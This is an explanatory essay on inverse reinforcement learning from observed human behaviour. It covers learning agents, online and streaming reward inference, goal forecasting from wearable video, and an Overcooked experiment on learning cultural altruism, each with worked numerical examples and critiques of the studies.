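A predictor can fail completely to recover the full reward function. Suppose there are three genres and Ana watches only thrillers from the first evening on. Her rewards for thrillers, comedies and documentaries might be 1/3 each, or 1, 0 and 0. Her regret is zero in both cases, and her choices give no evidence of which is true. The distance between the two reward functions is √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.82. Whatever the predictor estimates, its average error per film must be at least half that, about 0.41, in one of the two cases, however long it watches.

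This makes no difference while the service has thrillers. If it loses them, one Ana won't mind and the other will have nothing left that she enjoys. The record also fits any reward function that ranks no genre above thrillers, so the predictor can't even tell which genre she would choose instead.

### What a Boltzmann learner reveals

Copying the last choice works less well for a Boltzmann learner, who never stops making mistakes. But those mistakes are informative, because she makes costly ones less often. The predictor can count how often she chooses each genre and calculate a log-policy reward, normalised so that the rewards add up to zero:

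R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all actions)

Suppose Ana chooses thrillers, comedies and documentaries with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 1, the rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The gap between thrillers and comedies is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, and between comedies and documentaries it is log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. With β = 2, the same frequencies imply gaps half as large, 0.35 and 0.55, so the predictor has to know β in advance.

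The record also includes the period when she was still learning. Suppose she watched ten films of each genre before settling into these proportions. After 100 films the expected counts are 52, 31 and 17, which imply gaps of 0.52 and 0.60. After 1,000 films the gaps are 0.68 and 1.03, so her early experiments matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in general, with an error that comes partly from chance in the counts and partly from Ana's own mistakes about what she likes. If the total of her mistakes grows like √T, watching four times as long roughly halves the predictor's average error.

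The guarantee is weaker when some choices are rare. If the predictor measures the frequency of documentaries as 0.05 instead of 0.1, the lower gap rises from 1.10 to 1.79. An error of the same size for thrillers, 0.65 instead of 0.6, raises the upper gap only from 0.69 to 0.77. The error count in the proof also starts only after Ana has tried every option, since the logarithm of a zero frequency is infinite. With three genres that takes a few evenings, but with a catalogue of thousands of films she may never try them all.

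For the other two measures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total KL divergence growing no faster than about √T, with one state or several, and they show that such a result would limit the best-response error too. The question may be less open than their summary suggests. If an estimate is within ε of every true reward, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, so the averaging method already gives some guarantee once Ana has tried everything. The main advantage of the conjectured bound would be that it doesn't get worse when some choices are rare.

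### When the observer knows how she learns

The impossibility result for no-regret learners assumes that the predictor has no other information about how Ana learns. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show what the predictor can do if it also has her learning method. They study the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs.

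Suppose Ana samples all the genres in turn and drops one when its average reward falls behind the leader's by more than a margin that shrinks as she sees more films. In one version of this rule, over 10,000 choices, the margin is about 0.61 after 200 films of each genre and 0.30 after 800. Comedies must therefore be about 0.61 worse than her favourite if she drops them after 200 films, but only about 0.30 worse if she drops them after 800. A real viewer would not watch 800 comedies before giving up on them, but the example shows that an observer can learn the size of the gap from when she drops a genre, without seeing any rewards.

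The trick fails for a learner who explores at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best option found. This is also a no-regret method, but the length of the trial period doesn't depend on the rewards, so an observer can't use it to infer the size of the gaps. Guo and colleagues also prove that an observer's error in estimating an option's payoff can't shrink faster than about 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. Someone who quickly finds what she likes therefore leaves little evidence about the other options.

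Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, drop the requirement that the observer know the learner's exact method, but they infer only how much better the learner currently believes some options are than others, and those beliefs may be wrong. If Ana has seen one bad comedy, they would recover her low opinion of comedies but not how much she would enjoy them in the long run. Their observer uses how likely she is to pick each option and how uncertain she should be about it, given how often she has tried it. This works while she is still exploring. Once she almost always picks thrillers, very different beliefs about the other genres produce nearly the same choices.

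Estimating those probabilities is difficult because each evening yields only one choice. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues let the learner update its beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices so that the observer could count frequencies between updates, but people change their minds sooner than that. Other methods need different information about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the agent's learning rate, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) gives the observer the parameters of each successive policy.

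A learner can even reveal more than an expert. Giles and Chan imagine someone with two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. If the outcome is instead completely random, a person who knows this has no reason to favour either button, and their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who doesn't know this will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other.

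The same effect can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Suppose the Ana who loves arriving at the office and the Ana who is indifferent to it both start with no expectations. After a first trip, the one who loves arriving may hurry to repeat it before she has learned how unpleasant the hours there will be, while the indifferent one has no reason to change. Giles and Chan tested this in a small simulated world with four reward functions that all lead to the same settled behaviour. Watching the settled agent gave the observer no information about its reward. With β = 5, an observer watching a learning agent became almost certain of the right reward function within 500 demonstrations.

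The observer has to know that it is watching a learner. In another simulation with 25 possible rewards, the observer began by giving each a probability of 4 percent. It mistook the learner for an agent that had finished learning, and after 181 demonstrations its probability for the true reward was barely higher. Mistakes about how the agent learned did less damage. With a moderately wrong setting, the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent.

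### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an observer that also acts. In each round, the person asks for an option, a robot chooses an option, and the person receives a reward that the robot can't see. If the person knows what they like and makes only random mistakes, the robot can choose whatever they have asked for most often. The expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long they continue.

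This policy can fail a learner permanently. Suppose Ana knows how much she enjoys comedies, and the first thriller she sees happens to be terrible. She asks for comedies from then on, the robot supplies them, and neither finds out that she would have loved most thrillers. She might have got stuck without a robot too, but a better robot would have prevented it. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person usually asks for the option with the best average so far, a robot can make the average loss shrink to zero over time by continuing to try every option, but less and less often. This helps Ana learn what she likes while the robot learns from her.

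The people who learn best on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who stays with an option after a win and switches at random after a loss will keep making mistakes forever. But when the only rewards are wins and losses, the robot can work out the last reward from the person's next request, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards directly. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this strategy with a robot's help lost 3.5 on average, against 3.2 for the best strategy without help. When the robot assumed that people already knew what they liked, four of the five kinds of learner did worse than with no robot. The simulated learners were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues say that future work should use more realistic models of people.

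### Real learners and changing tastes

The proofs apply only if people learn well enough, and Nisan and Noti (2016) measured how well they learn in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*. They had 120 people bid for simulated advertising space in groups of five, with 1,500 auctions in 25 minutes. They randomly assigned each person a value for a click on their advertisement, so they could check an observer's inferences against the true value. Regret fell over time. In the second half, the players with the highest value earned within 6 percent of what the best fixed bid would have brought them. Those with the lowest value earned less than half of what their best fixed bid would have brought, mostly because they kept bidding too much in auctions they should have let others win.

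The observer in this experiment inferred values from bids using a method that Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos developed for Microsoft's advertising auctions in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015). The method assumes only that bidders have little regret. That is enough to narrow down a bidder's value because the observer knows the auction's rules and everyone's bids, and can calculate what any other bid would have earned at each possible value. Nobody can do that calculation for Ana's films. Even in the auction, where it is possible, Nisan and Noti found typical errors of 23 to 26 percent. The method overestimated how much clicks were worth to the low-value players because they overbid, and it infers higher values from higher bids.

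Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, prove that their recommender's guarantee weakens as its user learns more slowly. Some people's learning may never converge, in which case the total loss grows in proportion to time.

All the proofs about Ana's films also assume that her tastes are fixed. Suppose that after 500 films in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, she comes to prefer comedies and watches another 500 in the proportions 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The averaging method would estimate that she likes thrillers and comedies equally, which was never true. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026), which estimates how much viewers like a film genre from their past choices, leaves changing preferences to future work. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) allows preferences to change at any time,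 but its agent learns from feedback as well as from watching.

An observer could give recent films more weight, but it would then have less data about the rare choices that matter most for its estimates. If Ana gradually moves from comedies to thrillers, the observer would still face the harder problem of telling whether she is discovering a taste she always had or acquiring a new one, because her choices could be the same in both cases.

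## Simulations and robot trials of learning from observations as they arrive

An observer that watches Ana for years can't refit its whole model of her every time she acts. It needs a short summary of the past that it can revise with each new observation, and it has to decide how quickly to discount old behaviour.

Suppose Ana leaves work each evening and turns left towards the gym or right towards home. If she values exercise most, she turns left with probability 0.8. If she values rest most, she turns left with probability 0.4. Over three evenings she turns left, left and right. Under the exercise hypothesis, this sequence has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and under the rest hypothesis, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. An observer that began with even odds ends with odds of 4 to 3 in favour of exercise, a probability of about 57 percent. The observer can double the odds after each left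 turn and divide them by three after each right turn, so it needs to store only the current odds and not the record of past evenings.

This calculation gives Monday's turn the same weight as Wednesday's as evidence of Ana's present values. A forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1, gives older observations less weight by multiplying the logarithm of the odds before each new observation. With a factor of 0.5, the observer takes the square root of the odds each time. The first left turn gives odds of 2, which shrink to 1.41 before the second left turn doubles them to 2.83. Those shrink to 1.68, and the right turn cuts them to 0.56. The probability of exercise is now 36 percent, so the observer favours rest after the same three evenings.

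Any factor below about 0.85 reverses the conclusion. Forgetting also makes the order of the evenings matter. If Ana had turned right first and then left twice, the observer with a factor of 0.5 would put exercise at 68 percent, while the observer that forgets nothing would still put it at 57. Modelling the drift explicitly doesn't remove the problem. If the observer assumes a 10 percent chance each night that Ana has switched from one value to the other, it puts exercise at 46 percent after the original sequence.

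How fast values are assumed to drift can therefore determine the answer, and three evenings of observation provide almost no evidence about the true rate. With a longer record, the observer could test which factor best predicts Ana's next turn. But that test would measure how fast her behaviour changes, and a sprained ankle can change her behaviour without changing her values.

### Maximum entropy IRL

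Real observers have to compare far more than two hypotheses. Most online methods still adjust feature weights until the predicted feature totals match the observed ones. Many patterns of behaviour match the same totals, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them. Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, chooses the pattern that spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow.

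Suppose Ana has three routes home, which pass through zero, one or two blocks of park, and her walks average 1.43 blocks. That average doesn't determine how often she takes each route. She could take the one-block route four times in seven and the two-block route otherwise, but a model that assumed this would fail the first time she avoided the park. The maximum entropy distribution with the same average gives the three routes probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Each extra block doubles the probability, which corresponds to a reward of log 2, or 0.69, per block. In general, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the route's features and θ their weights.

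Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this becomes impractical for long records because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially. With four possible directions at each step, twenty steps allow about a trillion sequences. Another version of the method spreads probability over policies instead. There are many policies too, but their number doesn't grow with the length of the record.

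### Learning in sessions

Arora and colleagues' framework for online learning, incremental IRL (I2RL), divides observation into sessions. In each session, the learner revises its previous estimate of the reward using the observations made since the last session and a model of the person's world that leaves out the reward. Sessions can continue forever, or stop once new ones barely change how well the estimate explains all the observations so far.

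Their own method carries forward the number of trajectories so far, the average of each feature, and the reward weights. If Ana's first 100 walks averaged 1.4 blocks of park and the next session contains 10 walks averaging 0.3, the new average is (100 × 1.4 + 10 × 0.3)/110 = 1.3. The program can then delete the walks and refit the weights to the new average, starting from the old weights.

This summary has no forgetting factor. If Ana has just stopped liking parks, ten new walks lower her average only from 1.4 to 1.3, and the thousandth walk will count for even less. An observer could correct for this by understating the number of past walks it carries forward. Entering 10 instead of 100 would lower the average to 0.85, but the observer would have to choose that number, which raises the same problem as before.

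The method can also handle stretches that the observer doesn't see. Suppose Ana disappears behind a row of shops and reappears ten minutes later. The program lists the routes she could have taken, uses its current weights to estimate how likely each one is, and averages their features accordingly. It then refits the weights to the completed record and repeats both steps until the weights settle. The drawback is that the program relies on its current weights to fill the gap. If those weights indicate that Ana likes parks, it treats a route through a park behind the shops as likely, and it has no observations from the hidden stretch to correct this.

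*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) also accounts for sensor errors, such as when a camera may misclassify a blemished onion as a good one. A physical robot arm used this method to learn to sort onions on a conveyor. The method assumes that the robot already has a model of its sensors' errors.

Arora and colleagues tested I2RL in a simulated building. Two guards patrol a hallway, each able to see three squares ahead, and a robot watches from a fixed spot that shows it only part of the route. The robot has to infer the guards' goals, predict where they will go and slip past them to a target square. When the robot could see the whole patrol, it succeeded in about 65 percent of runs with I2RL. With a version that refitted the entire record each time, it never exceeded 40 percent. I2RL was also up to four times faster, and its estimates were about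 as accurate given enough observations.

When the robot could see little, the batch version ran out of time in more than half of its runs, so speed explains much of the difference in success. Speed explains less under full visibility, where only about 10 percent of batch runs timed out but the gap was at least 25 percentage points. Arora and colleagues say that other factors play a role but do not specify them.

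They also prove that with enough fully observed trajectories, the estimated weights explain the record almost as well as the true ones. The guarantee is loose. For six features, as in the patrol, and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula requires about 39,000 trajectories to be 95 percent sure of coming within one unit of log-likelihood. Even then the weights could be wrong, since very different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

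### Keeping only the latest observation

The program in Li and Burdick's *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) stores only the latest observation and the current parameters of the reward function. It uses the Boltzmann rule to predict what the person will do, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the action the person actually took more likely. To choose the direction of the adjustment, it calculates how a small change in reward would affect every action value Q. This is difficult because the formula for Q includes a maximum, and the best next action can switch abruptly, so Li and Burdick replace the maximum with a smooth approximation.

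Suppose the program tracks only how much more Ana values turning left than turning right, and currently estimates this gap at 1. It predicts a left turn with probability 73 percent. If she turns left, the gap rises by 0.27 times the learning rate, and if she turns right, it falls by 0.73 times the learning rate, so the less expected turn changes the estimate more. Each adjustment also reduces the effect of earlier ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, the influence of any one evening halves after roughly 35 more evenings, and at 0.01 after roughly 350. The learning rate therefore acts as a forgetting factor, whether or not it was chosen to account for changes in Ana's values.

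Li and Burdick chose theirs by hand. They motivate the method with a service robot whose user's preferences may change, but the true reward stays fixed throughout their tests. In one test, simulated agents moved around a grid with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The estimate grew closer to the true reward over 150,000 observations, or more than three months of watching at one observation a minute. In another, a cleaning robot watched 5,000 movements of a simulated resident and used less energy than one that cleaned every area equally. Li and Burdick assumed that dirt collects where the resident likes to be, so counting the resident's footsteps in each area might have worked about as well.

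Li and Burdick could score the estimate only because they had written the true reward themselves. The same is true of the patrol, where Arora and colleagues gave the guards a weight of 0.57 for moving to a new square and 0.43 for being in one region of the hallway. The simulated agents have a reward by construction, and it uses only features on the observer's list. Such tests can show whether a method recovers a reward of the assumed kind and how much time and memory it needs, but not that Ana has a reward of that kind. Nobody knows her true weights, so an estimate can't be checked against them.

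A longer list of features would help, and neural networks can learn their own. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) updates a neural-network reward after every observation without storing earlier ones. Its method resembles the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. Along with the reward parameters, it carries forward a matrix that sets how much each new observation can change them. This matrix could shrink towards zero, and the estimate would then stop responding to new observations, so the method adds a small fixed amount to the matrix at every step. A Kalman filter uses the same kind of term to represent how much a target may have moved, but Ghanem and colleagues treat the true reward as fixed.

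They also tested older deep methods on one observation at a time. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, three of these methods reached 92 to 95 percent of the expert's reward when they learned from whole recordings, but only 74 to 84 percent when they updated after every observation. The new method reached 99 percent. On a simulated running robot, the older methods did slightly better with one observation at a time than with whole recordings, but still scored close to zero, while the new method reached 49 percent.

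These tests are easier than learning from a real stream, since the program sees the same expert recording again in every episode, whereas it would see Ana's Tuesday only once. The matrix also grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the networks tested had only two layers of 16 units. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks a reward in real time while the observed agents are still learning, but its observer sees the agents' successive parameter estimates, which a camera can't record.

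### From video to states, actions and goals

All these methods receive a ready-made list of states and actions. *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2016) describes DARKO, a program that produces the list itself from the video of a camera on someone's hat. It starts with no states, goals or map, and adds them as the video comes in.

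The program works out the wearer's position from how the scene moves, and uses an image classifier to recognise objects that the wearer picks up or puts down. A state consists of the wearer's position, the objects in hand and the kind of room where the wearer last stopped. When the wearer stops again, the program records the spot as a goal and treats everything since the last stop as one episode. It then adjusts the reward weights by the difference between the expected and observed features, as in maximum entropy IRL.

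DARKO forecasts where the wearer is heading by comparing their progress towards each goal it has identified. If Ana visits the kitchen and the bedroom equally often, and her steps so far have improved her position by 2 units of value for reaching the kitchen and 1 unit for reaching the bedroom, then she is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be heading for the kitchen as for the bedroom.

Rhinehart and Kitani collected three or four long recordings in each of two homes, two offices and a laboratory. Each recording represents a full day. The table gives the average probability that DARKO assigned to the wearer's true goal.

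| Place | Even guess among known goals | From video | From hand-labelled goals and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 18% | 52% | 85% |
| Home 2 | 10% | 38% | 68% |
| Office 1 | 23% | 67% | 70% |
| Office 2 | 11% | 39% | 67% |
| Laboratory | 11% | 47% | 88% |

DARKO beat the four other forecasting methods in every place, but errors in reading the video lowered its score by 27 percentage points on average. The stop detector was right only 62 to 73 percent of the time, and the action recogniser 56 to 71 percent. Better vision would fix much of that, but DARKO would still count each stop as a goal. If Ana paused in the hallway to answer the phone, the hallway would become one of her goals.

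The goals are also simple. The wearers helped write their own scripts, such as fetching a snack and eating it in the dining room, and an episode took 21 seconds on average. In the laboratory, position alone predicted the goal as well as the full state did. Rhinehart and Kitani prove that DARKO's average regret approaches zero, but they measure it against the best fixed reward in hindsight. That is a low standard for a wearer whose tastes change, because no fixed reward would describe them well.

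Newer work gives the video to a general vision-language model, which can describe a goal in words without a list of rooms and objects. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, asked 348 people wearing smart glasses to act out 165 scripts, each with a known goal, such as finding out whether an item can be recycled. Given four similar goals to choose from, people watching the clips picked the right one 93 percent of the time and the best model 84 percent. When models had to name the goal themselves, the best score was 55 percent. Larger models did better in every family tested, and the best was GPT-4.1, so current models would probably score higher.

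The clips leave out most of what makes a stream difficult. The researchers began with 264 hours of video and kept 29 after removing poor recordings and everything outside the script. An assistant watching Ana would have to find the relevant 11 percent itself. It would also have to decide when she wants help, whereas in the benchmark the user has already asked for it.

Each model also received text descriptions of up to five earlier recordings of the same person, at most one of which was relevant. This history helped less than sound did. Giving the models only the relevant description improved results by up to 5.6 percentage points, so part of the difficulty was finding it among the others. This would be much harder with months of Ana's life to search.

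*EgoPro-Bench* (2026) tests personalised predictions of intent in continuous first-person video. One model trained for the benchmark got 72 percent of its proposed intents right, but found only half of the intents present. Results varied widely by activity, with a combined score of 72 percent for travel and 28 percent for navigation.

### A reward learned on a real robot arm

A robot trial can do without a known true reward because researchers can check whether the robot does the job. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, gave robot arms recordings of tasks that included neither the actions taken nor any reward. The program learns a reward that is high for changes in the recordings and low for changes the robot has produced itself. It also learns to predict the results of the robot's movements,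 and uses the reward and these predictions to plan.

In under 40 minutes, an arm learned to pick up an object and put it down in the right place. The best saved version of the program, which the researchers picked afterwards, succeeded in 82 percent of trials, and the final version in 68 percent. Behavioural cloning reached 12 percent although it also received the actions, and a reinforcement learning method that received both actions and a reward never succeeded. At first, when the arm missed its grip, it carried on with the demonstrated movement empty-handed. After about ten minutes it began to try again instead, which is an advantage of inferring a reward over copying.

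A robot arm that learned from a fixed camera alone pushed a block successfully in 63 percent of trials, compared with 26 percent for cloning. But the videos showed the robot itself, operated by a person. To learn from Ana, the robot would also have to translate her hand movements into gripper movements. A human operator also chose the recordings and reset the objects between attempts, so the robot never had to find the task in a continuous stream of observations.

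### Why neural networks learn badly from a stream

Han and colleagues' program updates itself as it runs, but it also stores its past interactions in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them. Most deep reinforcement learning does something similar, because neural networks often fail when they learn from each observation once and then discard it.

One reason is that neighbouring observations are alike. If Ana types for an hour, the network receives thousands of nearly identical frames, and each update changes weights that it also uses for cooking. By dinner time it may have lost much of what it had learned about cooking. A batch drawn from a buffer of past observations would mix typing with cooking. It would also dilute the effect of an outlier, which can distort the weights when the network learns from one observation at a time.

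Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, named this failure the stream barrier and proposed a set of remedies called Stream-X. A 2026 revision measures the problem across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. Standard methods restricted to one observation at a time performed little better than random play, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. Small buffers didn't reliably help either. This matters for a home assistant because storing months of raw video of Ana takes a lot of memory and invades her privacy.

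Stream-X rescales observations and rewards using running averages, keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range, and limits every update. It does this last step by dividing each new update to a weight by the largest recent update to that weight, a maximum that decays slowly. If recent updates were about size 1 and one of size 100 arrives, the weight moves no further than the normal maximum step. This protects the network from the outlier, but the next few ordinary updates count for only about a hundredth as much, so learning is slow until the maximum decays.

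With one group of settings per algorithm, Stream-X often matched methods that use buffers. It also coped with change in a simulation where the floor under a four-legged robot switched between grippy and slippery every two million steps. The Stream-X agent recovered after each switch and generally improved on later visits to the same surface. A standard method with a buffer of a million steps collapsed at the first switch and never recovered. Old data may have caused the initial collapse, but not the lasting failure, because the buffer had time to refill with new data. Elsayed and colleagues leave open how much of the advantage comes from discarding old data and how much from the other remedies.

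Stream-X was also run on a physical four-legged robot in a busy laboratory, where the robot learned over about ten hours to face a given direction while people moved around and daylight faded. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks stability differently, by choosing each step according to how much it should change the network's output instead of its weights. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes that robots have learned to reach for things and navigate from scratch in a stream, but that walking on four legs and handling objects are harder to learn this way.

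In all these streaming experiments, the designers supply the reward and the agent only has to learn how to earn it. An agent that also had to infer the reward would have to keep adjusting its behaviour as its estimate of the reward changed. Han and colleagues found that their learned reward changed quickly early in training and that the robot's policy lagged behind it, even with a full store of past experience to learn from.

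## A laboratory experiment on learning altruism from players of a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied IRL to people, whose true reward functions are unknown, unlike those of simulated agents. The team, based mainly at the University of Washington, proposes that an AI system could learn a community's values by watching it, as a child does. They tested this with altruism, meaning behaviour that benefits someone else to one's own disadvantage. Earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist than White Americans, so the team expected Latino players to give more help in a game.

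### The game and its players

Participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked* online. Each player controls a chef in one of two adjoining kitchens and has 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. Each soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The onions are near the stove in the left kitchen, but the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. One square between the kitchens is a bridge where a chef can leave an onion for the other. This takes time the giver could have spent making soup, so it lowers the giver's score.

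Everyone played three rounds. In Round 1 the participant had the easier kitchen, and the chef on the right called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2 they swapped sides. A random half of the participants now had a partner who left onions on the bridge, and the other half had one who never did. In Round 3 the participants returned to the easier kitchen. The partner was a computer program in every round, but the participants didn't know that.

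The sample was 300 US adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The difference was statistically significant (P < 0.001).

The difference between the groups is still small compared with the differences between individuals. The standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, which was larger than the average in each group. The published test result and group sizes imply an effect size of about 0.41 standard deviations. The paper also reports an effect size of 0.28, but that one compares Round 1 with Round 3. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, the two curves would overlap by about 84 percent, and a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant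 about 61 percent of the time. These two figures are rough because nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so the real curves must be lopsided.

Group membership accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in sharing. Knowing a player's group would therefore reduce the typical error in predicting how much that player shares by about 2 percent.

Some of the gap may reflect gender rather than culture. In an appendix, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared more than women in Round 1, and that this difference was twice as large as the gap between the cultural groups. Men made up 48 percent of the Latino sample but only 22 percent of the White sample. Even if men shared only 0.1 more onions per soup than women, this imbalance would produce about a quarter of the cultural gap. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the analysis controlled for gender, age and political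 orientation, but the agents learned from recordings that contained the gender imbalance.

The measure also depends on how well people cook. If two players each give away one onion, but one delivers two soups and the other four, the slower cook scores 0.5 and the faster one 0.25.

### A reward function for each group

To train the agents, Oliveira and colleagues cut the Round 1 recordings into short traces. Each begins when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player drops it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 ended at the bridge. These counts are hard to reconcile with the sharing rates. At three onions a soup, the other 2,482 onions could have made at most 827 soups, so players shared at least about 0.58 onions per soup, more than three times the average rate. Players who gave onions away but never finished a soup might explain part of the difference, depending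 on how they were counted in the averages.

The reward function is a small neural network that turns 18 numbers describing the game into a single reward. The researchers chose these numbers, which include the chef's position relative to the stove, whether there is an onion on the bridge, and whether the other chef is holding one. Training uses a deep-learning version of maximum entropy IRL, which adjusts the network so that the resulting policy visits each state about as often as the players did.

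The researchers trained one network on the Latino traces and another on the White traces. They also trained one only on shared onions, to represent a chef who always shares, and one only on cooked onions, to represent a chef who never does.

Both groups' reward functions assign a high value to onions in the player's own pot. The Latino group's function assigns a higher value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion. If onions in the player's own pot are worth 1, the other chef holding an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino group's function and 0.08 in the White group's.

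It is doubtful that those two numbers measure how much each group cares about the other chef, because a trace stops when the onion reaches the bridge, before the other chef can pick it up. Any onion the other chef holds during a trace is either an earlier gift or one that chef fetched without help.

To compare the networks as a whole, Oliveira and colleagues calculate a sharing ratio. They divide the average rescaled reward per step on an onion's path to the bridge by the same average on its path to the pot. If the path to the bridge averages 0.3 and the path to the pot 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio measures how rewarding sharing is under the learned function, not the proportion of onions an agent gives away. Even the agent that never shares has a ratio above zero, because some features, such as holding an onion, are rewarded on both paths.

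The agent that always shares had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino agent, the White agent and the agent that never shares. This order matches how the players behaved, so the training worked. But Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that copied each group's average behaviour would have produced the same order. The argument for inferring a reward is that the reward should still apply in situations the players never faced.

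### New kitchens and a new task

The first such test used six new kitchens, in which the researchers moved the player, the onions and the counters. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two and about the same number in one. Without further training, the Latino reward function gave a higher sharing ratio than the White one in all six. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a function that assigns more value to an onion on the bridge will tend to favour sharing wherever the bridge is. The study has no recordings of people in these kitchens, so it can't show whether Latino and White players would differ there as much as the agents do, or at all.

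The second test replaced onions with money. One agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2. At every step, each has expenses of 1 unit, or occasionally 2. Sometimes the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer one receives 2. At each of 100 steps, the first agent can keep its money or donate one unit.

A reward function for onions contains nothing about money, so the researchers translated it by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", worth 1, and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", worth 0.27 to the Latino agent and 0.08 to the White agent. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. Suppose a donation would keep the poorer agent solvent for one more step. The Latino agent would gain 0.27, but if the donation left it with nothing, it would lose 2: the reward of 1 for having money and the penalty of 1.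 Considering that step alone, the Latino agent should donate if its risk of going broke is below 13.5 percent. The limit for the White agent is 4 percent.

The Latino agent donated more often, even when the researchers changed the length of the task and the expenses. Both agents tended to give more when they were rich and the other had run out of money, which neither could have copied from the cooking game. But the main result follows almost directly from 0.27 being larger than 0.08, and the researchers themselves decided that holding an onion in the game is like having money to live on.

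No people took part in the donation task either. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running it with Latino and White participants, and say that a mismatch between participants and agents would mean the agents are culturally misaligned. They have reason to expect a mismatch, because in an experiment they cite, Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a change of description can alter what people give, a reward learned from a cooking game may predict their donations poorly.

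### Could an agent keep learning a culture's values?

Oliveira and colleagues write that their results point towards agents that become attuned to a culture by "continually learning and adjusting their behavior" as they observe and interact with people. The agents in the experiment did not learn or adjust continually. The researchers collected recordings over about ten months, sorted them by the group each player had named in a questionnaire, removed the moments when the player stood still, and trained each network on the finished set. An agent in a real neighbourhood would observe unsorted behaviour from everyone who lives there, and would have to work out whose culture it is learning.

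Some participants' behaviour did change during the experiment in a way that a continual learner would need to follow. Those whose partner helped them in Round 2 shared far more in Round 3 than in Round 1, which the researchers describe as a twofold increase. Those with the selfish partner hardly changed how much they shared. The gap between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in Round 1, although this doesn't prove that it had disappeared by Round 3.

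So a single minute with a generous partner changed how much people shared, perhaps by more than the cultural difference that the agents learned. The networks were trained only on Round 1. Updating them with Round 3 and checking their predictions would have been a modest test of continual learning. It would also have raised the problem of drift again, because a player who shares more after receiving help may have become more generous, or may always have believed in repaying kindness and only now had something to repay.

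In the University of Washington's account of the study, senior author Rajesh Rao suggests a less ambitious use, in which a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. This would need more varied data than one game provides, but the model wouldn't have to learn from a continuous stream of observations.

### What a group average leaves out

In either case, one reward function per culture describes an average. A group averages 0.25 shared onions per soup if a quarter of its members share one onion per soup and the rest share none, or if every member shares one onion for every four soups. A network trained on the pooled recordings would represent each group as a single chef who sometimes shares, though most members of the first group never do.

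The alternative is to form the groups from people's choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, argue that a society has several value systems, which a single average would misrepresent. Their method assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means and groups them by how much weight they give each one. It scores the result partly by how many of each person's judgements the assigned value system reproduces. Suppose 70 of 100 players would rather cook an onion and 30 would rather share it. One value system can match at most 70 percent of their judgements, while two can match all of them. The method also measures how often the value systems lead to different judgements, to avoid splitting people into groups that hardly differ.

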